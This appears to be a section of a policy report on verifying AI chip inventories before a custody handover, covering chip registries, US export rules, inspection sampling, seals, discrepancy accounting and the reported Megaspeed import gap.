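Two papers from 2023 are early sources for the idea. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* is mainly about verifying limits on AI training. It proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep enough information to show how each model was made. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could avoid these checks by stockpiling large numbers of untracked chips.

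Baker considers chip accounts in more detail and divides the work into three tasks: detecting chips on their way to undeclared sites, finding undeclared sites that host chips, and detecting tampering with chips at known sites. A registry can help most with the first task, because a transfer to an unknown buyer should leave a gap in it. Once the chips have arrived, inspectors need other evidence to find the site. Shavit, like Baker, relies partly on mechanisms built into the chips.

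The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track new chips from production onward, relying on the small number of companies that can manufacture them. For existing chips, each state would collect reports and sales records, and intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at suspicious sites would supplement them. The treaty would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, and each country could make its own checks on the other. Two separate sets of records would be harder to falsify than one if each side could test the other's entries.

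Under Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and states without certification could not import advanced chips. That would give importing countries a strong reason to keep good records. It would provide much less leverage over a state that makes its own accelerators or already has enough.

The closest thing to a working chip registry may be Fleet Intelligence, a data center monitoring tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. A program on each server collects information about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool also provides cryptographic attestation on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. In a typical attestation system, an inspector sends a random number,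 the chip signs it with a secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A copied label would not pass this check, but attestation alone does not establish where a chip is, because a genuine chip could sign from another building.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Those chips are about half a percent of the roughly 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. Customers not covered by an Nvidia mandate can choose whether to use the tool, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically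 receive location data from all those who do. Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from the time that network signals take to reach it, which could give inspectors another set of records to match.

A chip maker that runs a registry already knows its chips' serial numbers and can add old chips by installing software. But the registry covers only that company's products, and an operator who wants to hide a server can leave the software off. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its customers' good standing, so an inspectorate should treat its database as one source among several.

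### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, US law does not require anyone to register every AI chip, but it requires licenses for many exports, and the Commerce Department keeps the applications. These name buyers and quantities, but a license only gives permission to ship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes records that a congressional committee chair released on November 19. They show that by May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None of these chips had shipped as of May, so an inspectorate that treated approvals as deliveries would have looked for nearly 880,000 chips that had not arrived.

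The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the paper trail with an interim rule that took effect the day those records came out. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to US-headquartered companies in those countries need no license if the parties meet reporting requirements. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, except those to some preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

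The rule also creates records about who uses the chips. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, which multiplies speed by bits, so the limit is about 758 H100s. To show that they did not know of such access, exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

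For a handover, the most useful feature of these duties is that they can still apply to a chip after its first sale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control applies when a data center changes how it uses chips already in place, even if the current holder took no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The resulting records should help inspectors link rented chips to their users, but only for users in the restricted group.

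The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced. That system could have produced export records for many more countries.

Congress may soon go further. Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. Under the bill, every advanced chip would need a way of verifying its location before it could be exported, and exporters would have to report any credible sign that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. A House committee later approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

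A more flexible version from June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would accept regular audits or inventories at the customer's site as an alternative to electronic location checks. The Commerce Department could, but would not have to, keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry of exported chips. It could also require manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information.

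The June text has two gaps that would matter in a handover. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, where American laboratories have much of their compute. It also lets US-headquartered companies certify that all their chips abroad are accounted for, if the department is satisfied that they keep secure control of them. Self-certification may be reasonable for preventing smuggling, but it gives a custodian little independent evidence when the company under inspection signed the certificate.

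In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill, with minimal changes, in the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Nvidia and other companies had previously objected, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software abroad weakens that objection, though software designed for cooperative customers has not yet been shown to work against determined cheats.

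Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import figures alone would give inspectors a total to reconcile. If the disclosures also included serial numbers, inspectors could match each chip to the exporter's records.

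### The confidentiality objection

A full registry would reveal how much compute each company has, where it is and when the next delivery is due. Competitors would value that information, as would foreign militaries looking for targets. Baker expects chip users to object that verification could expose sensitive data and software to spies and saboteurs, and he accepts that even a data center's location can be sensitive. His main reply is that governments have disclosed comparable or more sensitive locations under nuclear agreements. A registry also needs only each chip's identifier, type, holder and location, not the data or software on it.

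Cryptography could limit what the inspectorate learns. On the baseline date, the laboratory could combine each chip's record with a long random number and run the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It would hand over only the fingerprints. If inspectors later checked one, the laboratory would reveal that record and its random number, and the inspectors would recompute the fingerprint. A match would show that the laboratory had not altered the record since the baseline date. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random numbers someone could hash all the likely ones and look for matches.

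This protects the laboratory's list but makes it harder to find what is missing from it. Inspectors found boards 1003 and 1005 by comparing the laboratory's records with the chip maker's shipments, which they can't do when the records are sealed. As a compromise, every record holder could compute fingerprints of the serial numbers with the same secret key. Matching numbers would produce matching fingerprints, and inspectors would ask for details only where a fingerprint had no match. Anyone with the key could still guess serial numbers and check them against the fingerprints, so the parties would need to trust whoever holds the key or do the matching on a secure computer they control jointly.

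Secrecy is a weaker objection for a laboratory that surrenders everything, because the custodian will soon have its chips and learn most of these details anyway. The chip maker's other customers have a stronger objection, because inspectors need to search their purchases for shell companies even though most of these customers have nothing to do with the handover. Limiting access to a small team that may report only suspicious matches would protect them better than a database open to every party.

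## Counting the chips in declared data centers

After matching the records, inspectors know which chips should be at each site, but they still have to check in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a system for counting chips in data centers could be ready in under a year, because it depends on access to buildings and needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. Gaps in monitoring matter less in a handover than under a permanent treaty, because the custodian takes over soon after the count.

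### The order of an inspection

For export-control inspections, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the operator first submit an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort the inspectors. The inspectors can then work out where every chip should be without revealing which ones they will ask to see.

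When inspectors arrive, they post someone at each exit, and nothing enters, leaves or changes rooms without their permission. The operator also lists the chips that moved in the previous few days. Otherwise it could explain any missing chip by claiming it had left the day before. Baker suggests requiring each site to hold every chip for some minimum time before shipping it onward, so that inspectors have a chance to see it.

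The inspectors next walk through the building with its plans, measuring rooms, following power cables and cooling pipes, and looking for doors or walls that aren't on the drawings. The walk-through also gives them a rough upper limit on the number of chips. If a building has space and cooling for only 60,000 chips, the operator can't have 100,000 working there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can notice such a mismatch even without a reliable list of serial numbers.

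The inspectors wait until then to draw a random sample of identifiers from the declaration and ask the operator to present those chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors can examine the chips at the rack, which is cheaper if they want to see many chips at one site, or the operator can send the chips to a neutral building.

For each chip, the inspectors compare the printed serial number with the electronic one and check the label for tampering. They should also switch the machine on and run a short calculation to check that it runs at the expected speed, because US prosecutors have alleged that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald regard serial numbers as a quick screen and cryptographic attestation as stronger confirmation. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a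 chip's security features. He expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find, so it's worth examining at least a few chips closely.

Finally, the inspectors photograph what they have checked and seal or film the halls until custody passes.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to examine every chip. If a share *m* of the declared chips is missing and they check *n* chosen at random, the chance that all *n* are present is about (1 − m)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

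detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − m)^n

If a site declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in place. After 300 checks, inspectors have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of having found at least one missing chip. If only 100 chips are missing, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice. In practice they wouldn't, which makes little difference for small samples but a lot for very large ones:

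| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks for 95% detection, by the formula | Checks if no chip is picked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 298 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 95,000 |

Sampling can therefore detect large losses but is unlikely to detect a handful of missing chips. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If the custodian is worried about losing 8,000 of the invented laboratory's 400,000 chips, or 2 percent, about 150 checks spread at random over all nine sites would be enough. A custodian who worries most about the newer, faster chips should sample each type separately.

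Some chips may be missing even if the sample is clean. After 300 checks with no gaps, the inspectors can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the chips are missing, which at this site could still be nearly 1,000 chips. This calculation assumes that they recognize every fake. If they would spot a fake only half the time, they need twice as many checks for the same confidence.

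### Random samples, short notice and whole racks

The formula works only if every declared chip has the same chance of selection. If inspectors always start with the rows nearest the door, the operator can keep those rows complete and remove chips from the back. Inspectors should therefore select chips with a random-number generator and reveal the selection only after the freeze has begun.

Short notice also makes it harder to hide a shortfall by borrowing chips. A thousand missing chips would fill 125 eight-chip servers, and a few trucks could bring that many in overnight from another company. Under the Additional Protocol, nuclear inspectors can demand access to declared sites at two hours' notice, down from 24 hours under the earlier rule, according to Baker. A laboratory that has agreed to a handover knows that inspectors are coming, but the inspectors can still keep the day, the order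 of the sites and the sample secret.

Racks make sampling harder because chips often go missing together. If the site's 100,000 chips are in GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 each, there are about 1,389 racks, and 1,000 missing chips could mean that 14 whole racks are gone. An inspector who picks four racks at random and checks for all 288 chips has only about a 4 percent chance of picking one of the missing racks. Choosing 300 chips individually would spread the checks over about 270 racks and bring the chance of detecting missing chips back to 95 percent.

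Reaching a single chip may require shutting down its rack, and many of the newest racks are liquid-cooled, so technicians may also have to disconnect pipes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* suggests an easier routine in which inspectors count the servers, check the total against the expected number, and choose a few at random for closer inspection. At the hypothetical site, inspectors could look into all 270 racks, read the serial numbers electronically, and take apart perhaps 20 machines. This would reliably reveal missing racks, but it would be less effective against a skilled forger who had replaced a few servers with convincing fakes.

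### Chips that were never on the list

No sample drawn from the declaration can find a chip that the laboratory left out of it. To look for such chips, Baker proposes separate "undeclared item inspections", which start from the building instead of the list. He considers four ways to hide chips at a declared data center:

| Where the extra chips are | How inspectors look for them |
|---|---|
| In the declared server rooms, among the listed chips | Count the chips and check the identifiers of a selection |
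| In areas that supposedly hold no chips | Search by eye and with detection equipment, and leave cameras behind |
| In concealed rooms | Compare the building with its plans, and watch for construction with cameras, microphones and satellites |
| In transit, as staff move them out of the inspectors' way | Search whatever leaves the building or a room not yet inspected |

Inspectors can use the sampling formula to look for unlisted chips by sampling from the racks instead of the declaration. They choose random rack positions, read the identifier of the chip in each one, and look it up in the declaration. If 1 percent of the chips in the halls are unlisted, checking 300 positions gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This method can't detect chips in a room that inspectors don't know about, because they can't include its positions in the sample.

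Finding concealed rooms depends on how good the building plans are and how persistently inspectors compare them with the walls. A large cluster is easy to recognize once someone opens the door because, as Scher and colleagues note, its racks and cooling equipment are obvious and specialized. A few servers in an electrical closet would be much easier to miss. Inspectors can also compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should need, though this won't reveal spare chips in a storeroom.

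Arms control offers a precedent for checking both a declared list and whether anything is missing from it. Under START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could confirm the declared number of items at a site and also "the absence of any other item of inspection", according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*. Inspectors also applied size criteria, so they didn't need to search containers too small to hold a missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so chip inspectors could rule out far fewer cupboards, crates and vehicles by size.

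### Counting the same chips twice

A laboratory with several sites could try to have the same chips counted more than once. Suppose site six should hold 40,000 chips but has only 36,000. Inspectors finish counting at site one on Tuesday. On Wednesday night, trucks carry 4,000 of the counted chips to site six, where technicians relabel them, and on Thursday the inspectors count 40,000 there. Both counts are accurate, but the total is 4,000 too high because it includes the moved chips twice.

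Electronic identifiers make it much harder to pass off a chip from one site as a chip missing from another, because a chip cannot sign with another chip's secret key. The substitution remains possible with older chips that lack secure keys, or if inspectors rely on labels and totals.

The most direct defense is to inspect all nine sites at once, but nine full counting teams would be expensive. Only the freeze on movements has to be simultaneous, so inspectors could arrive at every site at the same hour, stop all movements and guard the exits while a single team counted one site after another. With six people guarding each site in shifts, this would take 54 guards plus the counting team. After counting each site, the team could seal its halls and release most of its guards.

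Another option is to request chips from every site at the same time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this kind of request for exported chips, giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. To show that it was at the right site, the deadline would have to be shorter than the drive from the other sites, so the method works better for data centers that are far apart.

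### Seals, cameras and gates

The count starts to go out of date as soon as the freeze ends. If custody passes a month later, the inspectors need to know that nobody has swapped or removed chips since the count. They can put numbered seals on racks and doors, and cameras wherever someone could take a chip out.

A working data center can't stay sealed for long, because its hardware fails. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia data-center chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators had to replace about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year, or nine a week. For each one, staff would have to break a seal, record the old and new identifiers and apply another seal, preferably with an inspector watching. Switching off the sealed halls until the custodian arrives would be simpler, if the laboratory can spare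 the computing power.

Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would more likely install their own. The operator might otherwise replace the live feed with old or computer-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, each placed in view of another. They also describe a nuclear safeguards system that surrounds guarded items with both laser scanners and cameras, so anyone cheating would have to fool both at once.

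An inspectorate can also monitor the gates. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to check that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. START gave monitors similar rights, set out in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*. Scher and Thiergart think jointly monitored gates at AI data centers could be ready in under two years. The guards would have to search bags and toolboxes as well as trucks, but they would probably stay for weeks instead of years.

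### Inspectors, cost and disruption

Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that pace, ten inspectors would need about eight working days for 300 checks and fifteen weeks for 3,000. The shorter visit is similar to a count at a large nuclear facility, which can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. Shavit's inspectors would also read activity logs stored on each chip, so a team that only had to identify each chip and confirm that it works might be faster.

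If each inspector cost $2,000 a day, 300 checks would cost about $150,000 and 3,000 would cost about $1.5 million. A custodian could easily justify either amount for 100,000 H100s, which are worth $3.1 billion at $31,000 each. Routine inspections are harder to pay for. Avellar and Grunewald consider site visits too costly for regular use in US export control and would reserve them for risky shipments, with accredited private auditors sharing the work.

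A worldwide system would need a much larger staff. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year to detect large forbidden training runs among 10 million chips. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. For the roughly 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI now estimates, the same method would require about 460 inspectors if his other assumptions still held.

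Inspections also take chips out of service. Baker assumes that each examination idles 100 chips for a day, so 300 checks at the invented site would use 30,000 chip-days, or less than 0.1 percent of its yearly capacity. The 3,000-check sample would reach almost nine in ten racks, which is close to shutting the whole site for a day. Baker estimates that interruptions from chip inspections worldwide might cost 0.006 percent of global output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. He calls these figures extremely rough, and he deliberately made the chip estimate pessimistic by treating AI chips as the source of all economic output.

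### Secrecy, and what New START inspectors could see

For many governments, the bigger objection would be to letting foreign inspectors in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy and sovereignty among the likely objections to on-site inspections. An inspector who walks through a data center can learn how its owner connects the chips, how well it protects them and perhaps which customers use them. Someone with access to a running server might also be able to copy a model. A lab may be willing to hand over its chips but still want to keep its models and data private.

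Shavit's neutral inspection site addresses part of this problem. The operator removes the server's storage drives and sends the server to the site, so the inspectors never enter the data hall, but they also can't look for undeclared chips in the hall. At a military site, the parties might add a short escorted walk through the building, during which the operator covers screens and network equipment.

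Nuclear arms inspectors have faced a similar conflict. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited deployed warheads, so each side had to let the other count its warheads without revealing their design. Under the original START, inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type. New START inspectors counted the actual number, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, and each missile had a unique identifier. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) describes the new system as less costly and complex than the old one.

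A US negotiating draft from 2009, published by WikiLeaks as *cable 09STATE95978*, describes how inspectors could count warheads without seeing them uncovered. The inspectors would first look at the empty covers and measure them. The host would then put a fitted cover over each warhead, and the inspectors could view the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes from no more than five meters away. The final treaty may differ in these details.

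The covers themselves could cause suspicion. A US Department of Defense text on the earlier START inspections records an understanding that Russia would allow extra measurements, visual checks and seals for the cover on its SS-25 missile, to confirm that the host had installed it as agreed.

Covers would work less well for chips than for warheads. Under New START, each side worried that the other had more warheads than it admitted, and there was little reason to put a dummy under a cover because it would only have raised the owner's count. But a laboratory that has kept back 1,000 chips would gain by putting 1,000 dummies in their place, and a covered server could easily be a dummy. Inspectors would therefore need to check the covered machine's identity electronically. The operator could hide everything except the serial label and one data port, through which the chips would sign the inspectors'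 challenge and run a test calculation.

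## Finding and explaining discrepancies

After counting the chips at every declared site, inspectors compare the total with the laboratory's records. In an organization with hundreds of thousands of chips, the two will rarely agree, because staff repair, move and discard hardware faster than they update the records. The inspectors have to trace the difference chip by chip and decide how much of it they can leave unexplained.

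### The chip balance

The calculation is the one nuclear inspectors use for MUF, except that retired chips have a line of their own:

discrepancy = (opening stock + arrivals − departures − documented retirements) − physical count

A positive result is a shortage and a negative result is a surplus. Retirements are treated separately because a scrapped chip has no buyer who could confirm receiving it. They reduce the book inventory only if someone outside the laboratory has documented them.

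Suppose the invented laboratory started its accounting year with 310,000 chips. It received 130,000, sold or returned 28,000 and retired 12,000 with proper paperwork, so its books show 400,000 on the baseline date. The inspectors count on that same day, which means later movements can't explain a difference, and they find 391,000:

(310,000 + 130,000 − 28,000 − 12,000) − 391,000 = 9,000

The gap is only 2.25 percent of the stock, but 9,000 missing H100s would be serious because 8,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year. If the missing chips are all of the newer type, the gap is 22,500 H100-equivalents.

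The laboratory offers four explanations, and the inspectors check each one:

| Explanation | Chips | Gap still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Away at repair centers | 2,600 | 6,400 |
| Scrapped, but still in the books | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| On trucks between two sites | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Entered twice, once by label and once by electronic identifier | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Inspectors should accept an explanation for missing chips only if it identifies each chip by serial number. If the laboratory says that 2,600 missing chips are at repair centers, the centers have to supply 2,600 serial numbers, and these have to match the inventory entries for the chips the counting team could not find. If the centers confirmed only a total, the laboratory could use the same chips to explain two different gaps.

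The residue also depends on the rules for verifying destruction. If they follow Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and no inspector watched the laboratory destroy the 2,100 scrapped chips, those chips would count as unexplained again, raising the residue from 1,200 to 3,300.

### Causes and the evidence that settles them

Most causes of discrepancies leave a record with someone other than the lab, but each kind of evidence has a weakness that a dishonest lab could exploit.

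| Cause | Evidence that would settle it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Repair center's log, then the chip itself | The chip may have gone back months ago |
| Replacement | Warranty record linking the old and new numbers | The old chip may still work |
| Scrap | Recycler's certificate with serial numbers, and the remains | The recycler may have sold the chip instead |
| Transit | Carrier's records, then a check on arrival | The boxes may hold something else |
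| Sale, or return of a rented chip | Contract, payment, and the chip at its new site | The buyer may be a front |
| Duplicate entry | One purchase and one electronic identifier behind both entries | The second entry may belong to a real chip |
| Typing error | An unlisted chip whose number is nearly the same | Two real chips may have similar numbers |
| Miscount | Recount by another team while the hall stays sealed | Fakes can pass both counts |
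| Theft or diversion | Customs, bank and camera records, or the chip found elsewhere | False paperwork may point to an innocent cause |

Inspectors can begin with the cheapest checks. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest remote location checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They warn that checks based on signal delay reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, so location software would help little with the 1,900 chips on trucks. Inspectors would have to get the carrier's records and open the boxes when they arrive.

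If 1,200 chips remain unaccounted for, that does not show that anyone diverted them, but the inspectors can give the serial numbers to the chip maker, repair centers and cloud companies. If one of the chips turns up later, perhaps when its new owner makes a warranty claim, it could lead investigators to the others. The custodian should therefore keep the 1,200 listed as missing instead of writing them off.

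### How large an innocent gap could be

Published failure rates help inspectors judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they differ widely. The supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and faults in their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If Meta had replaced a chip after each interruption, it would have replaced about 9 percent of them a year. The true rate was probably lower, since technicians can often fix such faults without replacing anything.

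The number of chips away for repair at any moment also depends on how long repairs take:

chips away = chips held × yearly failure rate × repair time in days ÷ 365

With 400,000 chips and a 30-day repair, about 150 chips would be out for repair at any time at the lower failure rate and about 3,000 at the higher one. If staff send away a whole eight-chip server each time one chip fails, the lower figure rises to about 1,200. The laboratory's figure of 2,600 is possible, but it is high enough for inspectors to ask for the laboratory's own failure logs.

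Unrecorded scrapping could leave a larger gap. If the laboratory threw away every failed chip for a year, replaced none and recorded nothing, it would be short by 1,800 chips at the lower failure rate and 36,000 at the higher one. The actual gap of 9,000 lies between these figures, so failure rates alone can't establish whether scrapping explains it. They can still rule out some explanations, such as ordinary wear as the cause of 9,000 missing chips at a two-month-old site.

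### Why gains must not cancel losses

So far the inspectors have compared only totals. When they compare serial numbers, they find that 1,500 of the 391,000 chips they counted are not in the records. The other 389,500 chips each match an entry, so 10,500 of the 400,000 entries have no matching chip. The four explanations still cover 7,800 of these, which leaves 2,700 missing chips unexplained. The earlier figure of 1,200 was too low because the 1,500 unlisted chips offset 1,500 missing ones in the total.

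A surplus can be innocent. Staff may have installed a replacement without listing it, or a customer may keep its own servers in the laboratory's hall. But the laboratory may also have borrowed chips before the count to hide a shortage. Even an innocent surplus makes the records less trustworthy, because it shows that chips reached the laboratory without being recorded. Inspectors found these 1,500 only because they were at a declared site, and other unrecorded deliveries could have gone to an undeclared one.

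Inspectors can cancel an unlisted chip against a missing one if they can show that the two belong together. For example, a mistyped serial number produces both a missing chip and an unlisted one. An unrecorded replacement does too, and inspectors can cancel that pair once the repair center confirms the exchange. If inspectors find 900 such pairs and are left with 1,800 missing chips and 600 unlisted ones, they must investigate both groups. Subtracting one from the other would again give 1,200, which is only half of the 2,400 remaining discrepancies.

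The same rule applies across sites and chip types. A shortage of 500 chips at site six and a surplus of 500 at site two may be an unrecorded transfer, but only matching the serial numbers can confirm this. If 1,000 newer chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, are missing and 1,000 unlisted H100s are present, the chip count is right, but the lab has 1,500 fewer H100-equivalents than it recorded.

### Setting an alarm level

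A chip count has almost no measurement error, so inspectors should ask about every missing chip. Some losses will still go unexplained even when no one has cheated, because a recycler has closed or someone has lost a delivery note. The inspectorate needs to decide in advance how many unexplained losses it will accept before it stops the transfer, recounts the site and questions staff.

Inspectors can estimate how many chips honest mistakes would leave unexplained from how often the records omit a departure. They compare the laboratory's list of departures with the lists of buyers, repair centers and recyclers. Suppose each side omits about one departure in ten. If the omissions are unrelated, about one in a hundred will appear in neither set of records. The laboratory had roughly 40,000 departures and retirements during the year, so honest mistakes would leave roughly 400 chips unexplained,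 or one in every 1,000 in the books.

A site with 40,000 entries should then have about 40 unexplained losses. The alarm level must be higher, since an honest site will sometimes exceed 40 by chance. How much higher depends on whether mistakes affect single chips or whole batches, as when one lost delivery note leaves an entire rack unexplained. The table gives the smallest loss that honest mistakes would reach less than 1 percent of the time, using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events.

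| Each mistake affects | Expected losses at the site | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 40 chips | 56 chips |
| One eight-chip server | 5 servers | 12 servers, or 96 chips |
| One 72-chip rack | 0.56 racks | 4 racks, or 288 chips |

The alarm level for the whole laboratory would be 936 chips even if every mistake affected a full rack. The laboratory's 1,800 unexplained losses are about twice that, so the inspectors should escalate. The 600 unlisted chips need a separate alarm level.

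Under this method, the worse a laboratory's records are, the more chips it can lose before anyone raises the alarm. A laboratory that expects a handover might even neglect its bookkeeping. The inspectorate can prevent this by capping the alarm level well below the number of chips it considers dangerous. If honest mistakes alone would exceed the cap, the laboratory has to correct its records and undergo another count before the custodian accepts the account.

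### Small losses at many sites

If each site has a separate alarm, someone could take a few chips from every site without triggering any alarm. If a state declares 1,000 sites with 8,000 chips each, the same error rate would leave an average site missing one eight-chip server for innocent reasons. If mistakes affect whole servers, the alarm level is five missing servers, which an honest site would reach less than 1 percent of the time.

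Suppose the state secretly removes one server from every site. It gains 8,000 chips, enough to complete the year-long training run if they are H100s. About 98 percent of the sites stay below the alarm level. About 19 sites exceed it, compared with about four if the state had taken nothing, and inspectors find only a handful of missing servers at each of the 19.

Adding up the losses across all the sites exposes the scheme, because honest mistakes should leave about 1,000 servers missing and would rarely leave more than 1,075, but the total is about 2,000. Inspectors should therefore set an alarm threshold for the whole declaration as well as for each site. They should also keep a running total from one count to the next, because a state could take the servers over several years.

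The combined alarm works only if inspectors know the honest error rate fairly well. If they believed that two missing servers per site was normal, a total of 2,000 would not surprise them. A state could create that impression by stealing servers before the inspectors measured the error rate, but it would need help from staff at a great many sites, and any of them could reveal the theft.

### Megaspeed and 50,000 chips

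The largest publicly reported gap between chips imported and chips seen concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, a figure Thairath Online traces to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites.

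If Megaspeed had sold, returned or scrapped nothing, the chip balance would be 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000. Because most of the imports were recent models, Epoch AI puts the gap at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Ordinary failures could not account for the gap. Even at a failure rate of 9 percent a year, only about 12,000 of 136,000 chips would fail annually, and Megaspeed acquired many of them too recently for a full year of wear.

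Other innocent explanations are harder to rule out. The import figure runs through November 2025, so some chips may have been in warehouses or on their way to a data center when Nvidia made its catalog. Nvidia may not have seen every site, or Megaspeed may have resold chips lawfully. The two figures also come from different kinds of evidence, and the lower one was converted from counts of servers and racks. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips reached China.

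Megaspeed and Nvidia both rejected the suspicion when Bloomberg's report appeared. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Megaspeed said on December 23, 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it complied with export rules. Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed was owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Neither reply, as UA.News reports it, accounts for each of the 50,000 chips.

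The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on November 17. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The statement does not disclose what they found. It confirms that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out that it announces no charges against the company. Singapore's police have also been investigating since December 2025. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had begun an internal investigation, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026).

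Malaysian export records could settle part of the question. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send advanced US chips out of Malaysia. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry has never issued one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and is checking with customs whether any of the imported chips later left the country. If Speedmatrix has followed the rule, the chips that arrived after it took effect should still be in Malaysia, where inspectors could count them.

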